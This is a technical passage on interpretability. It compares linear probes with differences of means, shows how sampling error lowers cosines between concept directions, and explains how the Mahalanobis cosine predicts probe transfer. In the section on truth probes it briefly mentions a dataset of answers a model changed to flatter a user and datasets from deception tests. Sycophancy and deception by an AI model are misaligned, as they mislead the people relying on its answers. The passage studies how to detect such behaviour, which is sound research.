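With small samples, a probe's direction also depends on the training algorithm. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, some direction almost always separates the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained unpenalized probes on the image-recognition network ResNet50, using 50 images with each object and 50 without it. All 148 objects they tested were perfectly separable. When the classes are perfectly separable, lengthening the weight vector always improves the fit, so it grows without limit and only its direction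 is meaningful. Plain gradient descent tends toward the *maximum-margin* direction, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes, while Adam, another popular algorithm, gave weights with a clearly different distribution.

A shortage of examples can also make a probe resemble the difference of means. Suppose the activations vary evenly over far more dimensions than there are examples. After subtracting the overall mean, the examples are nearly at right angles to each other and about equally long. The maximum-margin probe then adds the positive examples and subtracts the negative ones with equal weight, so it points along the difference of means. This would happen even with random labels. Real activations vary unevenly, which weakens the effect, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a surprisingly high average cosine between their classifiers and differences of means.

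### How closely probes and differences of means agree

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared the two methods for compassion and honesty. They prompted each model to give both desirable and undesirable responses, averaged the activations over each response, and computed the cosine at every layer. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared the methods for the contrast between math problems and factual questions. The table gives the average cosines over layers from both studies. It also includes the results from the reasoning experiment, which come from late layers and use Σw in place of the difference of means.

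| Study | Concept | Model | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues | Compassion | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.99 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Compassion | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.98 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Honesty | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Honesty | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.80 |
| Nabi | Reasoning or factual recall | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.85 |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Leads to a correct answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 |
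| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Leads to a correct answer | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.23 |

Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower value for honesty in Qwen to overlap between the classes, which makes the classifier rotate away from the difference of means, δ, to reduce errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because overlap alone doesn't rotate the classifier when the classes are Gaussian and data is unlimited. Halving δ increases the overlap but doesn't change the direction of δ or of the classifier, Σ⁻¹δ.

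Overlap does matter for a maximum-margin probe, which points along the shortest line between the regions that the two classes occupy. When the classes are widely separated, this direction must be close to the difference of means. If every example lies within a distance r of its class mean and the means are a distance g apart, the cosine between the two directions is at least √(1 − 4r²/g²), which is 0.98 for g = 10r but only 0.87 for g = 4r.

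Sample size probably explains part of the remaining spread. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios per trait, so they had far fewer examples than Llama-3.3-70B has dimensions (8,192). Nabi had 400 examples in 1,024 dimensions. Mehrafarin and Konstas labeled every reasoning token. Llama's reasoning averaged 197 tokens per question, so even 100 questions would have produced almost 20,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions. The lowest cosines come from the study with the most examples per dimension, which is consistent with scarce examples pulling a probe toward the difference of means. But the studies also differ in concept, model and scaling. A direct test would be to train the same probe on increasingly large subsets of one dataset and measure how the cosine changes.

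An average over layers can also hide large differences. In Nabi's experiment, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.99 at layer 1, fell to about 0.73 near layer 15, and rose to 0.85–0.89 in late layers. Both directions had an AUROC of at least 0.99 throughout, so classification performance is no reason to prefer either. Nabi suggests that many directions separate these classes almost perfectly in the middle layers, and that the two methods find different ones.

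### The Assistant Axis and the first principal component

A principal component may not match a difference of means unless the data are carefully prepared. Lu and colleagues prepared their data in a way that favored a match. They had each model play 275 roles, with 1,200 responses per role, and averaged the activations over the responses that expressed the role well enough. They made separate vectors for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. Averaging removes most of the variation in the content of individual answers, so the principal components capture the main differences between characters.

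In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. Lu and colleagues located the default assistant along each component. It was only 3 percent of the range from one end of the first component, compared with 27 to 50 percent on the next nine. This helps explain why the first component has a high cosine with the contrast vector, which runs from the average role to the default assistant. As mentioned earlier, that cosine was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer.

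Uniform random vectors would be too lenient a baseline for these values. In one of the models, four components explained 70 percent of the variance among roles, so the first explained at least 17.5 percent. That share equals the average squared cosine between the role vectors and the first component, weighted by the vectors' squared length. An arbitrary role would therefore typically have a cosine with a magnitude of at least √0.175 ≈ 0.42. A value of 0.71 is still well above that, but much less unusual than it would be for random vectors in thousands of dimensions.

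The match also failed in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which hasn't been trained as an assistant. Its first component didn't clearly separate assistant-like roles from others, and the default activation wasn't at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the contrast vector for other models. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the same two methods and got cosines between −0.54 and 0.32. If a principal component and a difference of means agree closely on one dataset, researchers can't assume they will elsewhere.

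### The direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it

The difference between probes and differences of means resembles a distinction in how models might store features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives each feature two vectors, which need not be parallel. The model adds the *representation vector* a to the activation when the feature is present. The dot product of the *probe vector* b with the activation recovers the feature's strength. For accurate readings, b · a must be close to 1 for the same feature, and b must be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of all other features.

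Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). The probe vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" recover both features perfectly. The representation vectors have a cosine of 0.71, and the probe vectors have a cosine of −0.71. A researcher who used differences of means would conclude that the concepts are similar, while one who used probes would conclude that they are opposed.

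Garg and colleagues prove that the two vectors for a single feature can be almost orthogonal. Start with vectors of length 1 that are all nearly at right angles: one vector cᵢ for each feature, and two extra vectors p and q. Then set

aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq.

The dot product of aᵢ and bᵢ is about 1, and the dot product of aᵢ and bⱼ for different features is about 0, so the readings are accurate as long as few features are active at once. But all these vectors have length √(1 + λ²), so the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is only about 1/(1 + λ²), which is 0.1 for λ = 3. With the same λ, the representation vectors of any two features, related or not, have a cosine of λ²/(1 + λ²) = 0.9, because they all contain 3p.

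In practice, a penalty on the length of the probe vectors would remove part of this effect. The model writes nothing along q, so the 3q in each probe vector makes it longer without improving the readings. Removing the 3q would leave roughly cᵢ, whose cosine with aᵢ is 1/√10, or 0.32. This cosine is still below 1 because every active feature adds to the activation along p, so a good probe must have no component along p.

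Limiting the vectors' lengths rules out such extremes. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ and the reading error is below ε, the dot product of a feature's two vectors is at least 1 − ε, so their cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and almost no error, this cosine approaches 1, and the vectors of different features become nearly orthogonal. In the example with λ = 3, γ² is 10 and the cosine of 0.1 is at the bound. Vectors in real models may not be this short.

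Sparse autoencoders have both kinds of vectors. They use encoder weights to measure how strongly each feature is present in an activation, and decoder weights to reconstruct the activation from those features. Garg and colleagues argue that neither set is the "true" one. Researchers should therefore compare a difference of means with decoder weights and a probe with encoder weights, so that both vectors in each comparison are of the same kind.

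### What high and low agreement show

A low cosine between a probe and a difference of means isn't evidence that the model lacks a direction for the concept, or that one of the methods failed. To see whether covariance accounts for the gap, a researcher can multiply the probe weights w by the activation covariance matrix Σ and compare Σw with the difference of means. Retraining the probe with several regularization penalties shows how much its direction depends on that choice. Noise can also lower the cosine. Probe weights estimated from separate halves of the data tend to agree less with each other than differences of means do.

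High agreement shows that the choice between the two methods makes little difference for a particular set of texts, but it doesn't independently confirm the concept. Nabi argues that the average cosine of 0.85 is strong evidence because one method averages and the other optimizes. But both start from the same class difference, δ, and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is always positive, so with enough data their cosine is positive for any labels. If half the dimensions have a variance of 100 and the other half 1, random labels would give a cosine of about 0.20. With very few examples, they could give a cosine close to 1. The appropriate baseline is the cosine between the two methods' directions after shuffling the labels.

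Errors in the texts affect both methods, and agreement between their directions can't reveal them. In Nabi's data, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.99, so both directions could partly represent the vocabulary of math problems. In vision experiments by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, both methods relied heavily on the backgrounds of the images. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with unrelated ones, accuracy fell from 83 to 55 percent for the classifiers and from 80 to 54 percent for the differences of means (guessing gives 50 percent).

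They also trained probes without examples of the target object. For "horse", they collected horse-free images that the original probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a second probe to tell these apart from other horse-free images. Across all 148 objects, these second probes still detected the real object with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the originals. The average cosine between the two kinds of probe was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

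The texts can also define the wrong contrast. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used about 250 pairs of texts for each of 17 concepts, and the negative text in each pair was supposed to lack the concept. Human raters found that for moral valence, causation and deception, many of the negative texts expressed the opposite. The negatives for moral valence, for example, were morally bad rather than neutral, so the pairs yield a direction from bad to good instead of from neutral to moral. A probe can separate such pairs perfectly, and a difference of means would point along the same wrong contrast, so it took human raters to find the problem.

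## How much sampling error lowers the cosine

A researcher who repeats an extraction with the same method on new, equally well-chosen texts gets a somewhat different direction. This sampling error lowers the cosine between two estimates of the same concept, and usually between estimates of different concepts too. A cosine of 0.3 can mean that two concepts are weakly related, or that they are closely related but the researcher used too few texts to estimate their directions.

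### Two estimates of the same direction

Suppose a researcher has n pairs of contrasting texts and subtracts the activations within each pair. Let δ be the average difference over all possible pairs, and let Σ_Δ be the covariance matrix of the differences. If the n differences are independent, their average is δ + ε, where the error ε has covariance Σ_Δ/n.

Now take two such averages from separate pairs, v₁ = δ + ε₁ and v₂ = δ + ε₂. The errors are independent and average zero, so the dot product v₁ · v₂ averages ‖δ‖². The squared length of each vector averages ‖δ‖² + tr(Σ_Δ)/n, because errors add length whichever way they point. The expected cosine is therefore about

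r = ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + tr(Σ_Δ)/n) = 1 / (1 + tr(Σ_Δ)/(n‖δ‖²)).

With k = tr(Σ_Δ)/‖δ‖², this becomes r = n/(n + k), so the cosine reaches 0.5 at k pairs. For unpaired texts, tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋ replaces tr(Σ_Δ)/n.

The trace adds up the noise in every dimension, so the cosine can be very low even for a concept that is easy to detect. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the pair differences have a variance of 1 in every direction, and δ has length 8. Along δ, the differences average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, so the concept is easy to detect. But the total variance is 4,096 and ‖δ‖² is only 64, so k = 4,096/64 = 64. The table shows the expected cosine between two estimates, and between one estimate and δ. The second is √r because only the estimate contains noise.

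| Pairs n | Cosine between two estimates | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1,024 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Two directions, each estimated from 16 pairs, have a cosine of only 0.20, yet either one would score the positive text of a new pair above the negative text more than 99.9 percent of the time. Noise in all 4,096 dimensions lowers the cosine, but only the noise along one direction affects how a pair is scored.

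The formula works best when the noise is spread over many dimensions. In this example, the cosine between two estimates from 16 pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.015. If the same total noise had an effective dimension of 10, the standard deviation would be roughly 0.25, and two estimates of the same concept would sometimes have a negative cosine.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, tested how fast the noise shrinks with more examples. They compared a fixed set of concept examples with N randomly drawn ones and computed 50 vectors for each N between 10 and 300. The variance, summed over coordinates, fell roughly as 1/N for differences of means, logistic probes and support vector machines (another kind of linear classifier). This held for images, tables and text, including activations from the language model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct.

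The experiment used the same concept examples in every run, so it did not measure the error that comes from sampling them. Suppose a researcher has 50 concept examples, their total variance is 3,200, and ‖δ‖² is 64. With unlimited comparison examples, repeated runs would give the same vector. But a vector computed from 50 new concept examples would have an expected cosine with it of only 1/(1 + 3,200/(50 × 64)) = 0.5.

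### What happens with more data

Researchers can't observe δ, but they can estimate r by splitting their pairs into two halves and computing a direction from each. The cosine between the two is the *split-half agreement*. It understates how reproducible the full direction is, because each half has only half the data. Solving r = n/(n + k) for k/n gives (1 − r)/r, and doubling n halves this ratio. The expected cosine between two directions from twice as many pairs is therefore

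1 / (1 + (1 − r)/(2r)) = 2r/(1 + r).

If two estimates of the same direction from separate data have a cosine of r, then with m times as much data for each, their cosine becomes mr/(1 + (m − 1)r). For example, if the differences from single pairs have an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, two directions each estimated from 100 separate pairs should have a cosine of 10/10.9 = 0.92. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this rule in 1910 to estimate how much more reliable a psychological test would be if it were longer.

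Braun measured how quickly steering vectors stabilize in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each of 36 behaviors, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs at layer 13, then compared it with vectors computed from random subsets, 25 of each size. For most behaviors, the cosine with the reference passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, and he concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough.

Vectors from independent samples would agree less than this, because Braun's reference has little noise of its own and includes the pairs in the subset. For n pairs out of N, the expected cosine with the reference is

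√((1 + k/N) / (1 + k/n)).

A cosine of 0.9 between the vector from 100 pairs and the reference from all 500 implies a k of about 31. Two vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs would then have an expected cosine of 100/131, or 0.76. With Braun's usual sample of 250 pairs, the expected cosine between independent vectors would be 0.89 at the same k. Even if the pairs had no average difference, the vector from a subset of 100 would have a cosine of about √(100/500) = 0.45 with the reference.

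Behaviors that were easier to steer also converged faster in his experiment. Their pair differences pointed in more similar directions, which corresponds to a smaller k.

### Correcting the cosine between two concepts

Let δ_A and δ_B be the true directions for two concepts, and v_A and v_B their estimates. If the errors are independent, v_A · v_B still averages δ_A · δ_B, but noise makes both vectors longer. The *reliability* of an estimate is its expected cosine with a second estimate from equally many new pairs. If the reliabilities are r₁ and r₂, the squared lengths are about ‖δ_A‖²/r₁ and ‖δ_B‖²/r₂, so

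observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂).

Dividing the observed cosine by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two directions, estimates the true cosine. Spearman introduced this *correction for attenuation* in 1904 for correlations between test scores. The formula needs the reliabilities of the full-sample directions, so a researcher who has a split-half reliability r first converts it to 2r/(1 + r). The table shows two cases in which both directions are equally reliable.

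| Observed cosine | Split-half agreement | Full-sample reliability | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Sampling error accounts for most of the difference between 0.3 and 0.8 here. If the researcher had skipped the Spearman–Brown step in the first case and divided by 0.25, they would have gotten 1.2, which is impossible for a cosine.

When only one vector contains sampling error, as in a comparison between a difference of means and the model's output vector for a token, the divisor is √r₁. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses the same square root as a ceiling for a model's predictions of survey results. On the survey's ideology measure, two random halves of the human respondents correlated at 0.35, while one model's predictions correlated with a half-sample at 0.47. The second correlation can be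 higher because the predictions have no sampling noise of their own.

Researchers can also leave the cosine uncorrected and compare it with √(r₁r₂), the value expected if both concepts had the same direction. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) similarly treated two directions as indistinguishable when their cosine came close to a ceiling. One direction came from raising the stated cost of a missed diabetes diagnosis from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and the other from raising the cost of a false alarm in the same way. These changes should have opposite effects on a diagnosis. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, the cosine between the two directions stayed close to the ceiling for the first 30 layers and was around 0.8 in later ones. The activations apparently reflected the size of the stated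 number more than which error was costly.

The correction is unstable when reliability is low. In the first case in the table, the corrected cosine would be 1.0 if the reliabilities were 0.3 instead of 0.4, and 0.6 if they were 0.5. In the second case, an error of 0.01 in the reliabilities changes the result by less than 0.01.

Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated this problem for psychological experiments. With a true correlation of 0.80 and realistic noise, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10 percent exceeded 1. They also point out that testing more people makes a correlation more precise, but only more trials per person can reduce its downward bias. For a cosine, dimensions correspond to people and texts correspond to trials. In the 4,096-dimensional example,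 estimates from 16 pairs would nearly always have a cosine between 0.17 and 0.23, which is precise but far too low.

Split-half agreement can be negative, in which case the square root may not exist. According to *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), studies that compare models with brain recordings usually average the Spearman–Brown values over many splits and set a negative average to zero. But dividing by a ceiling of zero is impossible, so the true cosine remains unknown.

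The correction also assumes that noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n around a fixed direction. A difference of means meets this condition if the texts are a random sample. A penalized probe may not, because the direction it approaches can change with sample size, as the previous section explained. And the correction doesn't remove bias that every sample contains. In Kuli's split of the speakers, for example, the corrected cosine between anger and surprise would be 0.60/0.65 = 0.92 if both directions were equally reliable, but some of that similarity may come from subtracting neutral speech from both.

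### When the errors are not independent

Sampling error can raise the cosine if the two directions share some of it. Suppose a researcher subtracts the same neutral texts from texts for two concepts, and all three groups are equally large and equally noisy. The neutral mean then contributes the same half of the noise to both directions. With reliabilities of 0.4, noise makes up 60 percent of each vector's squared length, so the shared half alone produces a cosine of 0.3, even if δ_A and δ_B are at right angles. The correction would raise this to 0.75, so the first case in the table could also describe two unrelated concepts.

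If the positive texts for one concept are also the negative texts for another, the sampling error from those texts has opposite signs in the two directions and lowers their cosine.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether adding irrelevant text changed a model's accuracy more on questions where the model had been less certain. They used the model's answers without the added text to measure both its uncertainty and its change in accuracy. The correlation was strong when both measurements used the same answers, and so shared their error, but only 0.21 when each used separate answers.

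Shared topics or prompts have a similar effect and can also distort the reliabilities. Suppose ‖δ‖² is 1 and a dataset has four pairs on each of ten topics. Each topic shifts all its pairs by a common deviation with total variance 5, and each pair has its own deviation with total variance 20. There are two ways to split the 40 pairs.

- *Separate topics.* Each half has five topics and 20 pairs, so its noise is 5/5 + 20/20 = 2. The expected agreement is 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33, which the Spearman–Brown rule raises to 0.5.
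- *Shared topics.* Each half has two pairs from every topic. The average topic deviation, with an expected squared length of 5/10 = 0.5, is now the same in both halves and counts as signal. The agreement is 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6, which the rule raises to 0.75.

Directions from 40 pairs on ten new topics would have a cosine of 0.5 with the original, so only the first split gives the right answer. Writing more pairs on the same ten topics would not help much, because the 0.5 from the topics would remain. If the pairs for two concepts also share topics, the observed cosine between the concepts may be too high, while the inflated reliabilities make the correction too small. The first error raises the corrected cosine and the second lowers it, but they won't generally cancel.

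### Sentiment directions in three languages

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* keeps topics separate in this way. Native speakers of English, Hausa and Yoruba wrote 100 pairs of messages in each language, four pairs on each of 25 topics. One message in each pair was pleased and the other annoyed. The study used ten topics to choose a layer in each model and the other 15 to measure agreement. It split the 15 topics into groups of seven and eight, computed a difference of means from each group, and averaged the cosine between the two over 100 random splits.

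The table shows this agreement for activations at the final token. It also gives the accuracy of logistic probes that the study trained at the same layer on the ten selection topics and tested on the other 15.

| Model | English agreement | English accuracy | Hausa agreement | Hausa accuracy | Yoruba agreement | Yoruba accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 | 98.3% | 0.703 | 76.7% | 0.101 | 62.5% |
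| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 | 100% | 0.762 | 80.8% | 0.399 | 68.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 | 99.2% | 0.598 | 80.8% | 0.185 | 62.5% |
| AfroLlama V1 | 0.737 | 96.7% | 0.589 | 86.7% | 0.329 | 74.2% |

Every classifier scored above the 50 percent expected from guessing, even where the directions were barely similar. The study suggests that different topics may offer different clues to sentiment, so a classifier can succeed without a stable direction. Noise spread over many dimensions could also make the directions differ while the classifiers still work, as in the example with 16 pairs.

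With about 30 pairs per half, an agreement of 0.852 implies k ≈ 5, so about 47 pairs would be enough for a cosine of 0.9 between two English directions in Gemma 4 E2B. The Yoruba agreement of 0.101 implies k ≈ 270 and about 2,400 pairs, or 600 topics with four pairs each. The Yoruba estimate is very rough because the 95 percent interval for the agreement runs from −0.10 to 0.30. The required number could be closer to 620 pairs, or no amount of data might be enough.

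The order of the languages was more stable than the agreement values. The study repeated the analysis with 20 different choices of selection and evaluation topics. Agreement was highest in English and lowest in Yoruba in all 77 comparisons where every language had a usable layer, but the Yoruba value in Gemma 4 E2B ranged from −0.117 to 0.275. When the study averaged activations over all tokens instead, the order held in 56 of 65 comparisons.

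Agreement was lower in languages with higher *fertility*, the average number of tokens per word, which was about 1.1 in English, 1.8 to 2.0 in Hausa and 2.6 to 2.9 in Yoruba. Three languages are too few to show that fertility is the cause, especially since languages also differ in how much training text the models saw. Each language's three authors covered different topics, so separating the topics also partly separated the authors.

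The study also compared how well mean differences and probe weights agreed between halves of the data. In English at the final token of Gemma 4 E2B, the cosine between halves was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for probes. Mean differences agreed better in all 23 settings with a usable layer, and the interval for the difference in agreement excluded zero in 17. The comparison somewhat favors mean differences, because the study chose layers where they agreed well. Still, unstable probe weights can explain part of why the two methods give different directions. If both methods had the same true direction, a mean difference from one half and a probe from the other would have an expected cosine of only about √(0.858 × 0.516) = 0.67.

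To compare texts from different sources, the study calculated the attenuation ceiling √(r₁r₂), estimating each reliability from split halves. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E4B, the split-half agreement was 0.762 for native texts and 0.633 for machine translations from English. Applying the Spearman–Brown rule gives reliabilities of 0.865 and 0.775, and therefore a ceiling of 0.82. The observed cosine between the native and translated directions was 0.58, and correcting for attenuation raises it to 0.70. The corrected value may be too high because the native and translated texts covered the same topics.

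The study machine-translated native texts into English and back. Directions from the translated and original texts clearly shared sampling error because they came from the same sentences, and their cosine exceeded the ceiling in all 15 comparisons. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E4B, the cosine was 0.93 and the ceiling was 0.86, which would give a corrected value of 1.08, above the maximum possible cosine of 1. For Yoruba in the 12B model, the cosine was 0.52 and the ceiling was 0.29, which would give 1.78.

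High agreement can also come from a consistent difference in something other than the intended concept. The study checked for sentence length by computing a direction from shorter to longer message pairs and taking the absolute cosine between it and the sentiment direction. With AfroLlama's activations averaged over all tokens, the Yoruba sentiment direction at layer 2 had a split-half agreement of 0.943 on the selection topics. Its absolute cosine with the length direction was 0.997, so the direction that both halves reproduced was almost entirely sentence length.

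The study therefore considered only layers where this overlap was below 0.15, and none of AfroLlama's layers qualified in that setting. Moving the cutoff between 0.10 and 0.25 changed the chosen layer, or whether any layer qualified, in 8 of 24 settings.

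## What the cosine predicts about classification and steering

Researchers can estimate the cosine between two directions precisely and still not know what the directions do. The Mahalanobis cosine predicts almost exactly whether a probe trained on one dataset will classify another. It is much harder to predict whether two vectors will steer a model the same way, and vectors at right angles to each other can push a model toward the same behavior.

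### How truth probes transfer between datasets

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared Llama-3.3-70B probes trained on ten datasets about truth and honesty. Five of the datasets cover basic kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. A sixth contains answers the model changed to agree with a user. A seventh pairs true and false statements with a request to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements go against what the user expects. The other three come from earlier tests of deception.

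Every probe classified its own kind of data with an AUROC above 0.95. Probes for the five basic kinds of truth also worked on each other's data, but they did little better than chance on the flattering answers and the pretended dishonesty, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on pretended dishonesty had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the basic kinds, so it mostly ranked false statements above true ones.

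The study then compared each transfer AUROC with the cosine between two probes, one trained on the source data and one on the target data. In a linear fit, the Mahalanobis cosine, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data, explained 98 percent of the variance in AUROC. The raw cosine explained 56 percent. The squared rank correlation with AUROC was 0.95 for the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.75 for the raw cosine, so a higher raw cosine usually meant better transfer, but not by a predictable amount.

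The raw cosine does worse because it counts weights that hardly affect the scores. Suppose two probes both have weight 1 on a coordinate with variance 100. Each probe also has weights on thousands of coordinates with variance 0.01, with a total squared length of 9 and no relation to the other probe's weights there. Their raw cosine is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. But their scores have a covariance of 100 and variances of 100.09, so the Mahalanobis cosine is 100/100.09, or about 0.999. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, and the effective dimension of the truth data was below 100, so a probe could have many weights that hardly affect its scores.

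The raw cosine is also symmetric, so it can't reflect cases where a probe transfers better from A to B than from B to A. The Mahalanobis cosine can, because its covariance matrix comes from the target data.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* extended the test to 24 datasets and two more models. The new datasets cover gender classification and general language tasks, such as identifying a review's sentiment or a news story's topic.

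| Model and datasets | R² with Mahalanobis cosine | R² with raw cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The Llama-3.3-70B values in the table come from layer 33. At layers 20, 50 and 65, R² with the Mahalanobis cosine was between 0.96 and 0.99 for the truth datasets. Weighting each coordinate only by its own variance gave an R² of just 0.438 for truth at layer 33 and 0.002 for the general tasks, so the weighting also has to include the correlations between coordinates.

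### From the cosine to the AUROC

The same paper proves why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Suppose the two classes in the target data are equally large and a probe's scores follow a normal distribution within each class. Let δ be the difference between the class means and Σ_w the average within-class covariance. A probe with weights w has the *signal-to-noise ratio*

s = w · δ / √(wᵀΣ_w w).

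This is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations of the scores within a class.

To get the AUROC, take a random positive example and a random negative one and subtract their scores. The difference has mean w · δ and variance 2wᵀΣ_w w, because the variances of independent scores add up. The positive example scores higher if the difference is above zero, so

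AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The cosine compares w with the best linear classifier for the target data, w* = Σ_w⁻¹δ. Let z = √(δᵀΣ_w⁻¹δ) be the signal-to-noise ratio of w*, which is the highest that any linear probe can reach. The cosine uses the total covariance, Σ = Σ_w + δδᵀ/4. Since the length of w doesn't matter, we can scale it so that wᵀΣ_w w = 1, which makes w · δ equal to s. Then

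wᵀΣw* = s + sz²/4 = s(1 + z²/4),

wᵀΣw = 1 + s²/4,

w*ᵀΣw* = z² + z⁴/4 = z²(1 + z²/4).

Dividing the first line by the square roots of the other two gives

c = (s/z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)).

As the classes move farther apart, √(1 + z²/4)/z approaches 1/2, and the cosine approaches

c = s / √(4 + s²).

If w* separates the classes perfectly, its score is effectively the label. The Mahalanobis cosine is then the correlation between the other probe's score and the correct label, so it makes sense that the cosine tracks how well that probe classifies.

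Solving for s gives s = 2c/√(1 − c²), and therefore

AUROC = Φ(√2 × c / √(1 − c²)).

| Mahalanobis cosine | Signal-to-noise ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 2.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 4.13 | 0.998 |

The Mahalanobis cosine and the AUROC both level off as s grows, and they do so similarly enough that the AUROC rises almost linearly with the cosine. Each increase of 0.1 in the cosine adds about 0.06 to the AUROC, until the AUROC gets close to 1. A probe with a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.3 classifies the target data poorly, while one with 0.8 makes few ranking errors. A raw cosine of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any particular AUROC, because the raw cosine doesn't depend on the target data.

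### Where the conversion fails

The conversion assumes that a linear probe can separate the target classes almost perfectly. If the best probe has a lower signal-to-noise ratio z, the same cosine corresponds to a lower AUROC.

| Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC, perfectly separable classes | AUROC, z = 2 | AUROC, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

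When *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* pooled simulated tasks with a signal-to-noise ratio z between 0.1 and 2, R² fell to 0.67. The paper's estimates of z for the real datasets were all above 20. These are probably too high, because they were computed from the same examples as the covariance matrix, and some datasets have far fewer examples than dimensions. For comparison, an AUROC of 0.95 on new data corresponds to a z of 2.3. The overfitting may help the prediction, because when a target probe nearly reproduces the labels of its training examples, the cosine becomes a correlation with those labels.

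Class imbalance has the opposite effect. If a share π of the examples is positive, π(1 − π) replaces the factor 1/4 in the total covariance. With 2 percent positive examples and well-separated classes, a cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.94 instead of 0.67. When positives are rare, a score can rank nearly all of them above the negatives and still correlate only weakly with the label. In simulations that mixed tasks with 0.4 to 50 percent positives, R² was 0.84.

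Using the within-class covariance instead of the total makes the cosine exactly s/z. At z = 20, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 would have a cosine of just 0.13. On the truth data, using the within-class covariance lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.83. Using the difference of means instead of a probe as the target direction lowered R² to 0.79, because the difference of means can be far from the best classifier.

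A more practical limitation is that the method needs labeled examples from the target task to train the target probe, and a researcher who has those labels can measure the transfer AUROC directly. The cosine is therefore more useful for explaining why a probe transfers than for avoiding labeling. The paper suggests finding the target direction with unsupervised methods, which could remove the need for labels.

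A low cosine between two probes also doesn't rule out a direction that works for both tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a single probe trained on all ten datasets performed about as well on each as the best individual probe, even though probes trained on one dataset often performed poorly on another.

### Why a good classifier can be a poor steering vector

The same study looked for more of these general truth directions by repeatedly training a probe on all domains and removing its direction from the activations. The first five directions were orthogonal, so their raw cosines were zero, and each classified well across domains. Their scores must still be correlated if they all predict the same labels well. For example, if two probes' scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with the label, their correlation with each other is at least 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28.

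In the study, steering the model with truth directions specific to one domain raised its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering with the general direction slightly worsened performance, although that direction was the better classifier across domains. A probe can detect information that later layers don't use to produce the answer.

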